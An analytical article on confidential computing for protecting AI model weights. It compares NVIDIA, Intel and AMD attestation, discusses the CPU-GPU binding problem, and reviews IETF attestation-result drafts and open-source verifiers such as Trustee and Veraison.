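All this portability is between machines with NVIDIA GPUs. The first thing that ties a workload to NVIDIA is the driver, which sets up encryption with the GPU as well as passing it commands. When the VM starts, the driver and the GPU's firmware establish a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from that secret: six for the GPU's control processor, six for its security processor, and 32 for the eight engines that copy data. The VM encrypts the weights and puts them in shared memory that the host can see, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. The driver also loads the control processor's firmware, which the GPU runs only if NVIDIA has signed it.

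Much of this software is closed. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and of nvtrust, its attestation tools, but not of the GPU's firmware, the CUDA runtime or the part of the driver that applications call. Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travel between the VM and the GPU but couldn't assess the one CUDA programs use, because the code is closed. On another route, which carries commands to the control processor, they found that the driver encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. A hostile host could follow the status of calls and perhaps repeat, drop or reorder some of them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. A developer worried about such a flaw can't switch to another company's driver and has to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

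The workload is also tied to approved versions, because step 4 works only if NVIDIA has issued a manifest for the driver and VBIOS in use. A developer can also require an exact driver version in the key policy, as some of Intel's sample policies do with version 590.48.01. After the next driver update, that policy would block release of the key until someone edits it. If the policy doesn't name an exact version, NVIDIA alone decides which drivers are acceptable.

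Staying on an old version may not work indefinitely either. In the sample token in Intel's documentation, the certificates behind the manifests expire in October 2027 for the VBIOS and December 2027 for the driver. (The GPU's own certificate chain has a date in the year 9999.) Unless NVIDIA renews a manifest, a verifier that enforces those dates will eventually reject an unchanged configuration.

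NVIDIA also publishes lists of tested combinations. The CPU must be an Intel model with TDX or an AMD model with SEV, and NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, written for an early-access version of its confidential containers, covered only Hopper GPUs with one driver release and SEV-SNP processors, and described every other combination as not evaluated. A general release has followed, but NVIDIA still validates whole configurations. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a line for each layer, and the example specifies a particular Dell server, two AMD processors, a minimum version of the SEV-SNP firmware and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Other combinations may work, but the developer would have to test them.

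### One request for the CPU and the GPU

NRAS does not verify the CPU, and a GPU cannot protect the weights without a confidential VM. Intel (2026) describes a way to get one token that covers the CPU and the GPU. Intel's client software runs inside the VM and collects a signed TDX report from the CPU and a report and certificate chain from each GPU. It then sends everything to Intel Trust Authority in one request.

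Intel checks the TDX evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, which compares the measurements with NVIDIA's manifests and returns a token. Intel verifies the certificate on NVIDIA's token, then combines the token with the TDX results in a larger token, which it signs. The key service therefore needs to recognise only Intel's signature. Whether this also proves that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine is a separate problem, which the case for a common attestation format has to address.

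A key-release policy can use the combined token's overall result for all the GPUs or check each GPU's result separately. In one of Intel's examples, the first GPU passes and the second fails because its driver and VBIOS do not match the manifests, so the operator can take the second out of service and keep the first.

Another example, a sample combined token, shows why a policy should check more than the signature. The GPUs pass, but the TDX section labels the platform's security version as out of date and lists six Intel security advisories. Intel Trust Authority issues the token anyway and leaves the decision to whoever receives it. A key policy that checked only the issuer, the GPU result and the debugging status would release the weights to this machine. The developer has to add a condition on the platform's update status, or at least decide which of the advisories matter.

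One request to the service can cover up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA allowed no more than eight in a single confidential VM in August 2025, so the limit matters mainly for jobs that span several machines. Intel lists the H100 and B200 as supported and says that other models may work but that it has not verified them. Its client software also accepts the H200 and B100. The C version of the client returns an error if any GPU in the machine is an unsupported type.

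Growing from one GPU to several can also mean rewriting the policy. Intel is retiring its older single-GPU request in favour of a list format, and the replies have different structures. The older reply puts the GPU's claims at the top level of the GPU section, while the newer one puts a separate set of claims for each GPU one level down. A policy written for the old layout does not apply to the new requests, even if the CPU, the GPU model and both verifiers stay the same.

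The dependence on NRAS is more serious. If NVIDIA's service is down or times out, Intel returns no token, not even for the CPU half. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. Intel recommends building retries into the client. It also strongly recommends including an NVIDIA API key with each production request, because without one NVIDIA does not guarantee availability and may throttle the traffic. In practice, a customer of Intel's service therefore needs an arrangement with NVIDIA as well.

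Intel Trust Authority can instead use a local verifier, which performs the GPU comparison without calling NRAS. A failure of NRAS alone therefore need not stop the weights from loading, but the developer still depends on NVIDIA because the local verifier gets reference manifests and certificate revocation status from it. Intel says the local verifier's error handling does not yet match that of NRAS.

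A developer who starts on Azure faces a bigger gap. The combined request that Intel documents covers NVIDIA GPUs with TDX, but Azure's H100s are paired with AMD processors. Intel also offers GPU-only attestation, but warns that it is not a complete solution. On Azure, the developer would have to check the CPU through another verifier and combine the two results in the key policy or a broker. After a move to Google, the developer could use Intel's combined request, but the policy would change again. The claim that one service works in several clouds is largely true of NVIDIA's GPU verifier, but not yet of Intel's combined token for this developer.

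### Replacing NVIDIA with AMD

A developer has good reasons to want a second source of GPUs. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, has 432 GB of memory, so three of them could hold the 1 TB of weights that would need more than ten H100s. AMD sells it as part of Helios, a 72-GPU rack design, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the organisations that have chosen Helios. In its Helios brochure, AMD (2026) promises support from launch for common tools such as PyTorch and vLLM, so the software obstacle is smaller than it used to be, though code written directly for CUDA would still need porting.

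It is much less clear whether AMD's GPUs can also replace NVIDIA's attestation. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but does not mention attestation. The AMD product page for Helios adds isolation, device identity, encrypted memory and "continuous attestation at every layer". The brochure mentions attestation at run time and an identity for each device based on DICE, an industry scheme for deriving keys from a hardware secret and the firmware.

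AMD's paper on the CDNA 5 architecture, on which the MI455X is based, has the most specific description. According to the paper, the GPU has a silicon root of trust, supports SPDM, and has a TEE with trusted I/O, meaning a protected connection to the confidential VM. Encryption of the links between GPUs is optional, so a key policy for a model spread over several GPUs would need evidence that the operator has turned it on.

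On paper, the hardware has the parts it needs to identify itself and prove its state. For key release, a tenant also needs a way to request the report, and a verifier needs AMD's certificates, reference values and revocation data. AMD does not appear to have published a guide for tenants on requesting this report from an Instinct GPU. Its overview of the Helios software covers GPU drivers, a manager for the links between GPUs and a rack manager, but no attestation tool. AMD names no verifier in its launch documents, and Intel's list of supported GPUs contains only NVIDIA models.

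The CPU must also support device attestation. AMD's method is SEV-TIO, an extension of SEV. According to an AMD white paper, it lets a VM securely retrieve a device's identity and configuration and decide whether to trust it. If the VM accepts the device, the two can exchange data directly in private memory. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was still a technical preview in July 2025. A cloud would need to support SEV-TIO in its processors and hypervisor before a tenant could use it.

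As of early December 2026, no cloud appears to rent out AMD GPUs in confidential mode. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the MI400 family as extending the confidential domain to the GPU, but it lists AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle only as providers of confidential VMs based on AMD's CPUs. In July 2026, ITPro's *AMD adds Microsoft to its growing roster of Helios customers* reported that Azure would offer virtual machines with the MI455X, which belongs to the MI400 family. The report does not establish that these machines will run in confidential mode, and Microsoft's list of confidential GPU machines includes only the H100.

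| | NVIDIA H100 | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on the GPU | Yes | Yes, according to AMD |
| How a tenant gets a report | NVIDIA's attestation library and driver | No public instructions known |
| Who can verify it | NRAS, Intel Trust Authority or a local verifier | No verifier named by AMD |
| Clouds with a confidential VM | Azure and Google Cloud, among others | None known |

The position could change quickly. AMD expected volume deployments of Helios in the second half of 2026, so cloud services built on it are new. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), AMD named confidential computing as one of six themes for its future AI hardware. The MI430X, the version AMD aims at government-backed "sovereign AI" and scientific computing, is due later, with first shipments in early 2027 according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*.

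AMD's older GPUs are not an alternative. For the MI350P, a card from the previous generation, AMD (2026) lists secure boot and an attestation feature that verifies the GPU's authenticity. It attributes the card's "Confidential AI" to a combination with EPYC processors and SEV, and does not describe a TEE on the GPU. SEV protects the weights in the VM's memory, but the GPU processes them after they leave that memory. A developer comparing this card with an H100 would need to find out what protects the weights at that point, because verifying that the card is genuine does not establish that they are protected.

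Shared standards should make a later switch easier. AMD's MI455X and NVIDIA's GPUs both use SPDM. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and AMD's MI400 family also support TDISP, a protocol that governs how a confidential VM admits a device to its protected memory. TDISP lets a cloud reuse some of the same machinery for both makers' GPUs. The key policy would still have to change, because it requires NVIDIA's `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` claim to be true, and evidence from an AMD GPU doesn't include that claim. For now, a developer can move the model to AMD GPUs only by giving up the GPU check, which doesn't count as a substitution under the definition of portability used here.

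There is even less information about attesting Intel's own accelerators. Intel's guide to GPU attestation covers only NVIDIA's GPUs. Even if Intel's accelerators can produce suitable evidence, a developer should not assume that Trust Authority would accept it just because Intel makes both.

### Trusting the chipmaker instead

The main objection to the chipmakers' services is that they move the dependence from the cloud to the chipmaker. NVIDIA makes the GPU, holds its root key, signs its firmware, writes its driver, publishes the reference values, decides which certificates to revoke and runs the verification service. Critics of Amazon's Nitro complain that Amazon vouches for its own product, and NVIDIA does the same. A developer who loses confidence in Google can move an H100 workload to Azure, but no other company supplies attested GPUs in the large clouds if the developer stops trusting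 NVIDIA.

The chipmakers argue that anyone who uses a chip already trusts its maker. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a chain of trust in which each layer is trusted because of the one below it, down to a root that the user accepts without further proof. For an NVIDIA GPU, that root is in the chip, along with a key that NVIDIA put there. NVIDIA could therefore forge a report with a valid signature even if someone else ran the verifier. On this view, having NVIDIA check the report instead of the cloud provider gives no new party the ability to steal the weights, and takes that ability away from the cloud provider. A thief would need both to control the machine and to defeat the chipmaker's check, and normally no single company can do both.

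That answer is convincing about forgery, but attestation also involves judgement. Someone has to decide when a flaw is bad enough to withdraw a firmware version, and a chipmaker may hesitate to fail thousands of its customers' machines at once. Intel's sample token is mildly reassuring because it lists problems with Intel's own platform. But it also shows how a chipmaker can avoid the decision by reporting the flaw, issuing the token anyway and leaving it to the customer to reject the machine.

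Trusting NVIDIA's hardware also doesn't guarantee that its attestation service will be available. If NVIDIA's servers go down, a GPU that a developer has already paid for keeps its key and firmware, but a newly started VM may be unable to get its weights. The same would happen if NVIDIA refused to serve a customer because of a commercial dispute or a government order. A cloud's own attestation service has a similar weakness, but its failure affects only that cloud, whereas an outage at NRAS could stop new confidential GPU workloads on every cloud that relies on it. Keeping a second copy of the weights and keys at another cloud would not protect a developer from such an outage if both clouds rely on NRAS.

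## The case for a common attestation format

Developers would depend much less on any one verifier if they could easily replace it with another. Switching now requires new code, because each verifier's token has its own structure and claim names. The IETF's remote attestation working group (RATS) is trying to remove this obstacle by standardising the attestation result. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) argues that without common definitions every relying party has to learn the syntax and semantics of many vendors' products, which it calls "not a reasonable ask". If all verifiers issued results with the same structure and meaning, a key service could apply one policy to all of them. A developer who changed verifier, chip or cloud would then only have to update the list of signers that the key service accepts.

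AMD, Intel and NVIDIA could keep their own evidence formats under this plan, since verifiers would do the translating. But a result about an AI machine has to cover at least two chips, and a good format does not by itself establish that those chips are in the same machine.

### Proving that the CPU and GPU belong together

Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A has a genuine TDX processor and a GPU with its confidential mode switched off. Server B has a correctly configured H100. When the VM on server A requests a report from its GPU, the operator forwards the request to server B and returns the H100's report. The CPU and GPU reports both have valid signatures from genuine chips, so a verifier that checks them separately accepts both. The key service then releases the key, and if nothing else ties the VM to the attested GPU, the VM sends the decrypted weights to the unprotected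 GPU on server A. This is the binding problem, and it has several partial solutions.

The simplest way to link the CPU and GPU reports is a shared nonce, which the verifier requires both chips to include in what they sign. This proves that both chips produced their reports after the verifier sent the nonce, so nobody can combine a fresh CPU report with an old GPU report. It does not prove where the chips are, because the operator can forward the nonce to another server along with the request.

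Another method uses the CPU's report to carry extra data. A TDX report has a 64-byte field that software in the VM can fill with a nonce, a public key or a hash of something longer. The VM could create a key pair, obtain the GPU's report and fill the field with

$D = H(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, R_{GPU})$

where $n$ is the nonce, $pk$ is the public key, $R_{GPU}$ is the GPU's signed report and $H$ is a hash with a 64-byte output. The verifier recomputes $D$ and compares. The operator can no longer exchange the GPU report after the CPU has signed, and the key service can encrypt its secret to $pk$ so that only this VM can read it. But Intel's hardware signs whatever the VM puts in the field. If the VM accepted a report from server B, $D$ faithfully records the wrong GPU.

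An authenticated channel between the VM and the GPU closes most of the remaining gap. According to Gu and colleagues, device attestation is meant to prove to a confidential VM that it is communicating with a genuine, uncompromised GPU. To do that, the VM must confirm that the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session signed the report. The operator's trick fails because the GPU on server A lacks the private key of the GPU on server B.

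However, the VM makes this check internally, and the key service depends entirely on the VM's software to report it. The key policy therefore has to cover that software's measurements as well as the two chips. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for confidential machines managed by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many servers. The design accordingly treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in the machine's combined report. A channel also doesn't prove where the GPU is, since it works equally well if someone relays the traffic to a GPU elsewhere.

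*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, a September 2026 draft by Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, approaches the problem from the server operator's side. A "lead attester", such as the server's own security chip, signs one token containing the verifier's nonce, the lead attester's own measurements and a hash of each device's evidence. Each device's evidence is sent with the token in its original form and with the device's own signature, so the software that gathers the evidence can lose or mislabel a report but can't forge one.

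To detect a GPU from the wrong server, the verifier also needs a trusted record of which device identities belong in which machine. It would then reject the report from server B because that GPU is not listed under server A. Sun and colleagues concede that their format alone cannot detect the substitution. Even with the record, the format does not prove which slot a device occupies or rule out a relay on the bus. Anyone who steals the lead attester's key can also forge the combined token, but not the devices' own signatures.

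The draft doesn't cover attestation by tenants, so a developer who rents a VM couldn't use it as it stands. Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026) are working on the tenant's side in *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, which would standardize the format of the evidence that a GPU or network card gives a VM before the VM uses it.

### Four tiers of trust

The proposed common format for results is the EAT Attestation Result (EAR). It builds on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a general token format that the IETF has already published. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) gives each component its own part of the token, called a submodule. Each submodule has a status and normally a "trustworthiness vector", a set of scores for up to eight aspects of the component, including its identity, its hardware, its configuration and the programs it runs.

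A score is a single small number, and its range determines its tier:

| Tier | Standard values | What the verifier is asserting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 | Nothing, because evidence is missing or the verifier can't interpret it |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | This aspect of the component is in order |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | There is a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | This aspect is untrustworthy |

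Negative numbers are for reasons the standard does not define or for faults in the verifier itself. If several values apply, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier. A component's status can be no better than its worst score, and the whole machine's status can be no better than that of its worst component. A key service can therefore start with a short rule that requires a signature from a verifier it trusts and an overall status of "affirming".

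Voit and colleagues keep the number of scores small because, they argue, different verifiers would support different subsets of a long list, and each relying party would have to reconcile them. They also want each value defined exactly, because a verifier without exact definitions will attach a lot of raw data and leave the hard decisions to whoever receives it.

The short rule can fail to protect weights, as an example in the EAR draft shows. An Arm machine has one part for the platform and another for the realm, which contains the customer's software. The verifier can verify the platform but may have no reference values for the customer's programs. In that case, it gives the realm a good score for identity and no score for its programs, but the realm's status is still "affirming". Fossati and colleagues say that the relying party, or someone else downstream, has to complete the check. A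 key service that checked only the status would release the weights to a genuine machine running unknown software, so the developer's policy also has to require an affirming score for the programs.

The format and the tier definitions are still drafts. The May 2026 versions of both expired in November, which is normal because each version of an Internet-Draft lasts at most six months. The software is also at an early stage. Project Veraison, an open-source attestation project, rated its Go library for these tokens as alpha and its C and Rust libraries as pre-alpha.

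### A single token for TDX and its GPUs

EAR leaves open what each component's part should contain. Xia and Yu, with co-authors at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, fill in those details in a profile for TDX VMs with confidential NVIDIA GPUs on Azure (version 02, July 2026). They expect several relying parties with different regulatory duties to use several verifiers, and want each party to be able to read every result without custom parsing.

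The profile contains a long sample token. This shortened version keeps the claims that matter most for releasing a key, with some of the nesting removed:

```
{
  "ear_all_submods_bound": "true",
  "ear_status": "affirming",
  "submods": {
    "tdx": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_evidence_claims": { "tdx_td_attributes_debug": false },
      "ear_verifier_claims": { "attester_tcb_status": "OutOfDate" }
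    },
    "cvm_guest": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_managed_keysets": { "ephemeral-transfer-keys": [ (RSA key) ] },
      "ear_verifier_claims": {
        "x_ms_compliance_status": "azure-compliant-cvm-guestvm" }
    },
    "gpu_0": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_nvidia_purpose": "CC-Bounce-Buffer",
      "ear_verifier_claims": {
        "unmatched_env": [ "GB100 Fuses", (boot firmware) ] }
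    }
  }
}
```

The token has one part for the TDX platform, one for the guest operating system in the VM, and one for each GPU. All are affirming, so the overall status can be affirming too.

The profile addresses the binding problem with the claim `ear_all_submods_bound`, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". "True" means that the verifier considers all the parts provably tied to each other. Xia and Yu intend the relying party to release a secret only if every component is both bound and trusted, but they do not specify how a verifier should establish the binding. One verifier might write "true" after seeing a shared nonce, and another only after confirming an authenticated channel. In the sample, only the GPU's part records the nonce from its evidence, so the recipient can't even confirm that the two chips answered the same challenge. The claim is also optional, so the developer's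 policy should refuse to release the key if the claim is absent.

The guest's part contains the public key for delivering secrets, under `ear_managed_keysets`. The verifier extracts this key from the evidence. In the sample, it is an RSA key that belongs to the VM's vTPM. The key service uses it to encrypt the weight key, as in Azure's existing key release, but here any key service that supports the profile could find the public key.

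The token lists what the machine reported in `ear_evidence_claims` and what the verifier concluded in `ear_verifier_claims`. The verifier copies the value showing that debugging is off from the TDX report, but it determines that the platform's security version is out of date by checking Intel's records. A key service with a different policy can apply its own rule to the reported values. It still has to trust the verifier to have checked the signatures and copied the values correctly, unless the token includes the raw evidence, which is optional.

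Even with both kinds of claim, a developer may not be able to write a policy that accepts only image M. The guest's part, like Azure's existing token, lists the vTPM registers that the verifier checked but omits their values. The TDX part includes the values of Intel's own registers, but the developer would have to find out which of them, if any, cover the model server on Azure's machines.

### Azure, TDX and NVIDIA

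The profile covers one cloud, one CPU technology and one GPU maker. Azure's H100 machines have AMD processors, so the developer in the running example could not get such a token for them. Google's H100 machines have TDX, but the guest's part of the token describes an Azure VM. It includes Microsoft's compliance verdict and an Azure VM identifier.

In Xia and Yu's previous version, from May 2026, many guest claims began with `azurevm_`. Two months later, most of these began with `tpm_`, so `azurevm_osdistro` became `tpm_osdistro`. Several of the definitions still refer to Azure, though, and some claims describe Windows features that mean little on the Linux machines most AI developers use. Anyone who wrote a key policy for the May version would have had to rewrite it in July. This is a normal risk of using a draft, but it's a good reason to wait until the names settle before building a production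 key service on this one.

The profile also departs from the base format it extends in its name for the container of reported facts, which Fossati and colleagues call `ear_attester_claims` and Xia and Yu call `ear_evidence_claims`. The base format requires receivers to ignore any claim they do not recognise. A general EAR library could therefore read the status of each part correctly but silently skip both the reported facts and the claim about binding. A key service using such a library would receive "affirming" and might release the key even if `ear_all_submods_bound` were "false". The mismatch may not last, since Fossati and colleagues thank several of Xia and Yu's co-authors for comments on the base format.

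Xia and Yu also assume that the hardware stays fixed after the VM starts. The token describes the machine only as it was when it produced the evidence, so adding a GPU later must either be blocked or trigger a new attestation of the whole machine. If the host is the suspected attacker, software in the VM has to enforce this. The sample token is valid for eight hours, long enough for the hardware to change. An operator who replaces a failed GPU should expect to need a new token before loading weights onto the replacement.

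### A model spread over eight GPUs

For large models, the most important limit is that Xia and Yu assume GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. They also assume that each GPU keeps any secret it receives inside its own protected memory.

A 500 GB model split evenly across eight 80 GB GPUs puts 62.5 GB of weights on each. Each GPU computes part of the answer, so the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results constantly, normally over NVLink. The profile excludes this arrangement because the intermediate results are derived from users' prompts and the model's weights, and so are confidential too. A token for this machine could have eight affirming GPU parts and still provide no information about the links between the GPUs, because the profile has no claim for whether a link is encrypted or which GPUs it connects.

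The developer could stay within the profile by running a separate smaller model on each GPU. Routing traffic between GPUs through the VM's protected memory may also satisfy the assumption, but it would slow the model down. The remaining choice is to use NVLink and check the links another way.

That last choice makes sense only on Blackwell, since Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a TDX machine whose encrypted links protect weights, prompts and cached results as they move between GPUs. The exclusion therefore comes from the profile, not the newer chips. A later version could add a claim that the links are encrypted and that every GPU on them appears in the token. Until then, a developer with a model of this size needs an NVIDIA-specific rule, which is the kind a common format is supposed to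 make unnecessary.

### Several verifiers working together

A common format is also useful when no single verifier can check the whole machine. In *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect this to be the usual case. A data centre may add thousands of new accelerators, and keeping one verifier up to date with them may not be worthwhile. A chipmaker may not want to give its reference values to an outside verifier, and a verifier's owner may want to keep its policy private. They observe that today's systems already mix verifiers from component makers, integrators and the machine's own environment.

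The draft describes two arrangements. In the hierarchical one, a lead verifier splits up the machine's evidence, sends each piece to a suitable component verifier, and combines the results. Intel Trust Authority already does something similar when it embeds NVIDIA's token in its own. In the cascaded one, each verifier checks what evidence it can, adds its result and forwards everything to the next. The combined verdict then returns along the same route.

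The hierarchical arrangement suits portability better because the developer could replace the CPU's verifier without changing the lead verifier or the key policy. However, it adds a dependence on the lead verifier, which Deshpande and colleagues describe as a single point of failure for trust, because a compromised one can approve a malicious machine or combine results wrongly. They recommend that it protect its keys, keep its operations open to audit and accept only signed partial results. If it passes those signed results on, the key service can check NVIDIA's signature itself, so a compromised lead verifier can't forge NVIDIA's approval. In a cascade, the relying party has to trust every verifier, because any of them can drop evidence or insert a false result.

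Like RFC 9334, the draft defines no message formats, so it needs something like EAR. It also does not specify how a lead verifier should choose the other verifiers. In a February 2026 talk, *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing Workloads*, Deshpande (2026) said that work on an open-source lead verifier had only recently begun. The lead verifier would send each piece of evidence to a client for the right service, such as NVIDIA's verifier, and combine the results.

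The RATS group adopted the draft in spring 2026 over a strong objection. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who has also studied Arm's attestation evidence, wrote that the text failed to explain the security and privacy risks and encouraged "blind trust in vendors". Smith (2026), writing as a chair of the group, replied in *Re: Call for adoption* that Sardar was asking for more guidance on risks, which the group could add after adoption. Adoption means the group has taken over the work, not that it has approved the content. The adopted version expired on 6 November 2026, apparently without a successor.

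The vocabulary is unfinished too. RFC 9334 has one diagram of a machine made up of several attesters. In *Composite Attesters*, Richardson, Birkholz and Deshpande found the diagram accurate but too simple for the many ways real products combine components, which had made it hard for engineers to understand each other. When they presented the work at an IETF meeting in Montreal, they had identified seven classes of composite attester "so far". In August 2026, *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier draft with a short notice that the work had moved to the group's wiki. A wiki is easier to revise, but a contract or key policy can't cite it as a stable definition the way it could cite a published RFC. For now, two suppliers that both advertise composite attestation may mean different arrangements with different gaps.

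### What "affirming" means

Two verifiers can produce tokens with identical structure and disagree about what deserves a pass. The common format settles the syntax, but each verifier assigns its scores under its own policy. The sample token is a good illustration, because all three of its parts are affirming despite findings that a cautious developer might reject:

| Finding in the sample token | Status in the sample | What a stricter policy might give |
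|---|---|---|
| The TDX platform is out of date, with two Intel security advisories | Affirming | Warning or contraindicated |
| The verifier had no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its boot firmware | Affirming | Warning |

Neither result breaks the profile's rules. In checking the GPU's evidence, the verifier found missing reference values but no conflicting ones, and the profile does not specify whether missing values should count against the GPU. The sample was clearly made up to show the layout, since its hardware model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while its measurements are for GB100, a Blackwell chip. It therefore does not show that Intel or NVIDIA would approve such a machine in practice, but a key policy that required only "affirming" and "true" would accept it.

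If the developer switches from a strict verifier to a lenient one, the parser still works, the signature is valid, and the key policy only needs to be updated with the new signer. But the weights can now go to machines that the old verifier would have refused. With a common format, the developer may not notice the weaker guarantee, whereas a change of format would at least have caused an error.

After Deshpande's talk, an audience member objected that nobody outside Intel and NVIDIA knows what policies their verifiers apply. Deshpande replied that a lead verifier can combine the results if those verifiers offer a standard interface, and that it is up to the vendors to implement the policies. This is correct about interoperability, but the developer still gets a result whose criteria may be secret.

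EAR partly addresses this by letting a token list identifiers for the policies that the verifier applied. The key service can then accept only policies the developer has reviewed. The sample's TDX part includes the policy name `tdx-default-v1`, and its guest part includes a hash of the policy. The hash is more useful because it changes whenever the policy does, whereas the owner of a named policy could alter it and keep the name. Either identifier helps only if the verifier publishes the policy.

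The developer can also look past the status and require specific facts, such as a current security version and no missing reference values. Because these facts have names like `attester_tcb_status` that come from one vendor's part of the profile, the developer has to rewrite each such condition for another chip. A policy based only on tiers is easy to move between chips, but it leaves the judgement to the verifier. The more of that judgement the developer takes back, the more the policy depends on particular hardware. Voit and colleagues partly accept this, saying that relying parties need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent and should ask for proof of which type they are dealing with.

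### Extending a first profile

Xia and Yu encourage other verifier providers to adopt and extend the profile. They describe the all-or-nothing rule as a deliberate choice for a base scenario and say that the design can accommodate new technologies without disrupting existing deployments. The profile's history gives this some support. Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues (2024), in *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result*, covered only Intel's CPU technology. Two years later, much the same group had added GPUs and brought in a co-author from NVIDIA.

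The structure should make further additions fairly easy. To describe Azure's existing H100 machines, someone would have to define a part for SEV-SNP but could leave the GPU part unchanged. A version for Google Cloud could reuse the TDX and GPU parts but would need a different guest part. In both cases the developer would keep most of the parser and some of the policy, which is less work than handling three unrelated tokens. Whether these additions are made depends on companies outside the present group, since neither AMD nor Google has a co-author on the profile. The RATS group had not adopted the profile either.

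Extensions also create a risk during the changeover, because receivers ignore claims they don't recognize. This is harmless when a claim only adds description. But if a future profile added a claim that NVLink encryption is off, an older key service would ignore it and release the weights. The developer would have to update the key policy to require proof of encrypted links before moving any model onto machines that need it.

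## The case for verifiers run by the workload's owner

A common format makes verifiers easier to replace, but whoever runs the verifier still decides which machines pass. Some developers want to make that decision themselves by running both the verifier and the key service from open-source code, on machines that the model's cloud does not control. The cloud company could still switch off a rented machine, and a chipmaker could still sign a false report, but neither would decide when to release a key. The workload's owner would also write the policy and so know exactly what a pass means.

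### How Trustee releases a key

Trustee is an open-source verifier and key service from the Confidential Containers project, which runs Kubernetes containers inside confidential VMs. Confidential Containers' *Architecture* sets out how a VM obtains a key:

1. An agent in the VM collects the evidence. If the VM has a GPU, the agent collects the GPU's evidence first and puts a hash of it in the CPU's report, so that nobody can swap or remove the GPU evidence on the way.
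2. The agent sends everything to Trustee's key broker over a secure channel that is tied to this fresh evidence.
3. The broker separates the CPU and GPU evidence and passes both to the attestation service, which has a plug-in for each platform. The plug-in checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturer and extracts the claims.
4. An attestation policy compares the claims with reference values, which a separate service stores. The attestation service then issues an EAR token with one part, and one trustworthiness vector, for each device.
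5. A second policy, in the key broker, reads the token and the name of the requested key. If the policy allows the request, the broker fetches the key from its own storage or an external key manager and sends it to the VM.

Having two policies helps with portability. The attestation policy has to match how a particular VM boots, but the broker's policy generally uses only trustworthiness scores, so the owner can keep it when the chip changes. The CPU signs the hash of whatever GPU report the VM has accepted, so the hash in step 1 doesn't solve the binding problem.

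A default installation of Trustee also leaves NVIDIA involved in the decision, because it uses NRAS to evaluate GPU evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. In the manual for Red Hat's supported version, *Chapter 1. Discover* describes Trustee as a proxy that forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and applies the owner's policy to the answer. Trustee also has a local mode that needs no connection to NVIDIA, but the owner has to enter the GPU's expected hashes by hand. Red Hat did not support this mode in version 1.12 of its container product. The next version made confidential GPUs generally available on customers' own servers, but Red Hat still describes their attestation as running through NRAS.

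### Trustee and Veraison

Project Veraison also maintains an open-source verifier that issues EAR tokens. The verifier doesn't release keys, so the owner has to connect it to a separate key service.

| | Trustee | Veraison |
|---|---|---|
| CPU platforms | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA, IBM Secure Execution, Hygon CSV | Arm CCA, AMD SEV-SNP, several schemes for TPMs and small devices |
| GPUs | NVIDIA | In development in February 2026 |
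| Releases keys | Yes | No |
| Where plug-ins run | Inside the verifier's own process | In separate processes |

Confidential Containers' *Attestation Service (AS)* (2025) lists most of Trustee's CPU platforms. It counts TDX and SEV-SNP on Azure as two additional platforms because Azure wraps the evidence in its vTPM. GPU support is newer. *Attesting Confidential Devices and Provisioning Secure Workload Identities with Trustee*, a September 2025 KVM Forum talk, presented the first version, which was for VMs with a device such as an H100 attached before they start. Red Hat now supports NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX B200 with Intel TDX.

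Veraison's November 2024 release, listed in pkg.go.dev's *scheme* (2024), covered Arm CCA and various TPM and device schemes but neither TDX nor SEV-SNP. Oracle (2025) contributed a SEV-SNP plug-in soon afterwards. For GPUs, Deshpande listed Veraison's library for device attestation as work in progress. The developer in the running example would do better with Trustee because it covers the SEV-SNP processors in Azure's H100 machines, the TDX processors in Google's, and the GPUs in both.

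Neither project can add AMD's MI455X until AMD publishes instructions for attesting it.

### Verification code that comes with the evidence

Every plug-in adds risk because it parses data that an attacker may have written. In *TrustMee* (2026), Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues count 11 plug-ins in Trustee. These run with the verifier's full privileges and rely on large libraries such as OpenSSL, which has had flaws that let attackers run their own code. A bug in the plug-in for an obscure chip could therefore let an attacker falsify results for every other chip. Veraison reduces this danger by running plug-ins in separate processes, but these are still ordinary programs. A cautious owner will install as few plug-ins as possible, which leaves new chips without support.

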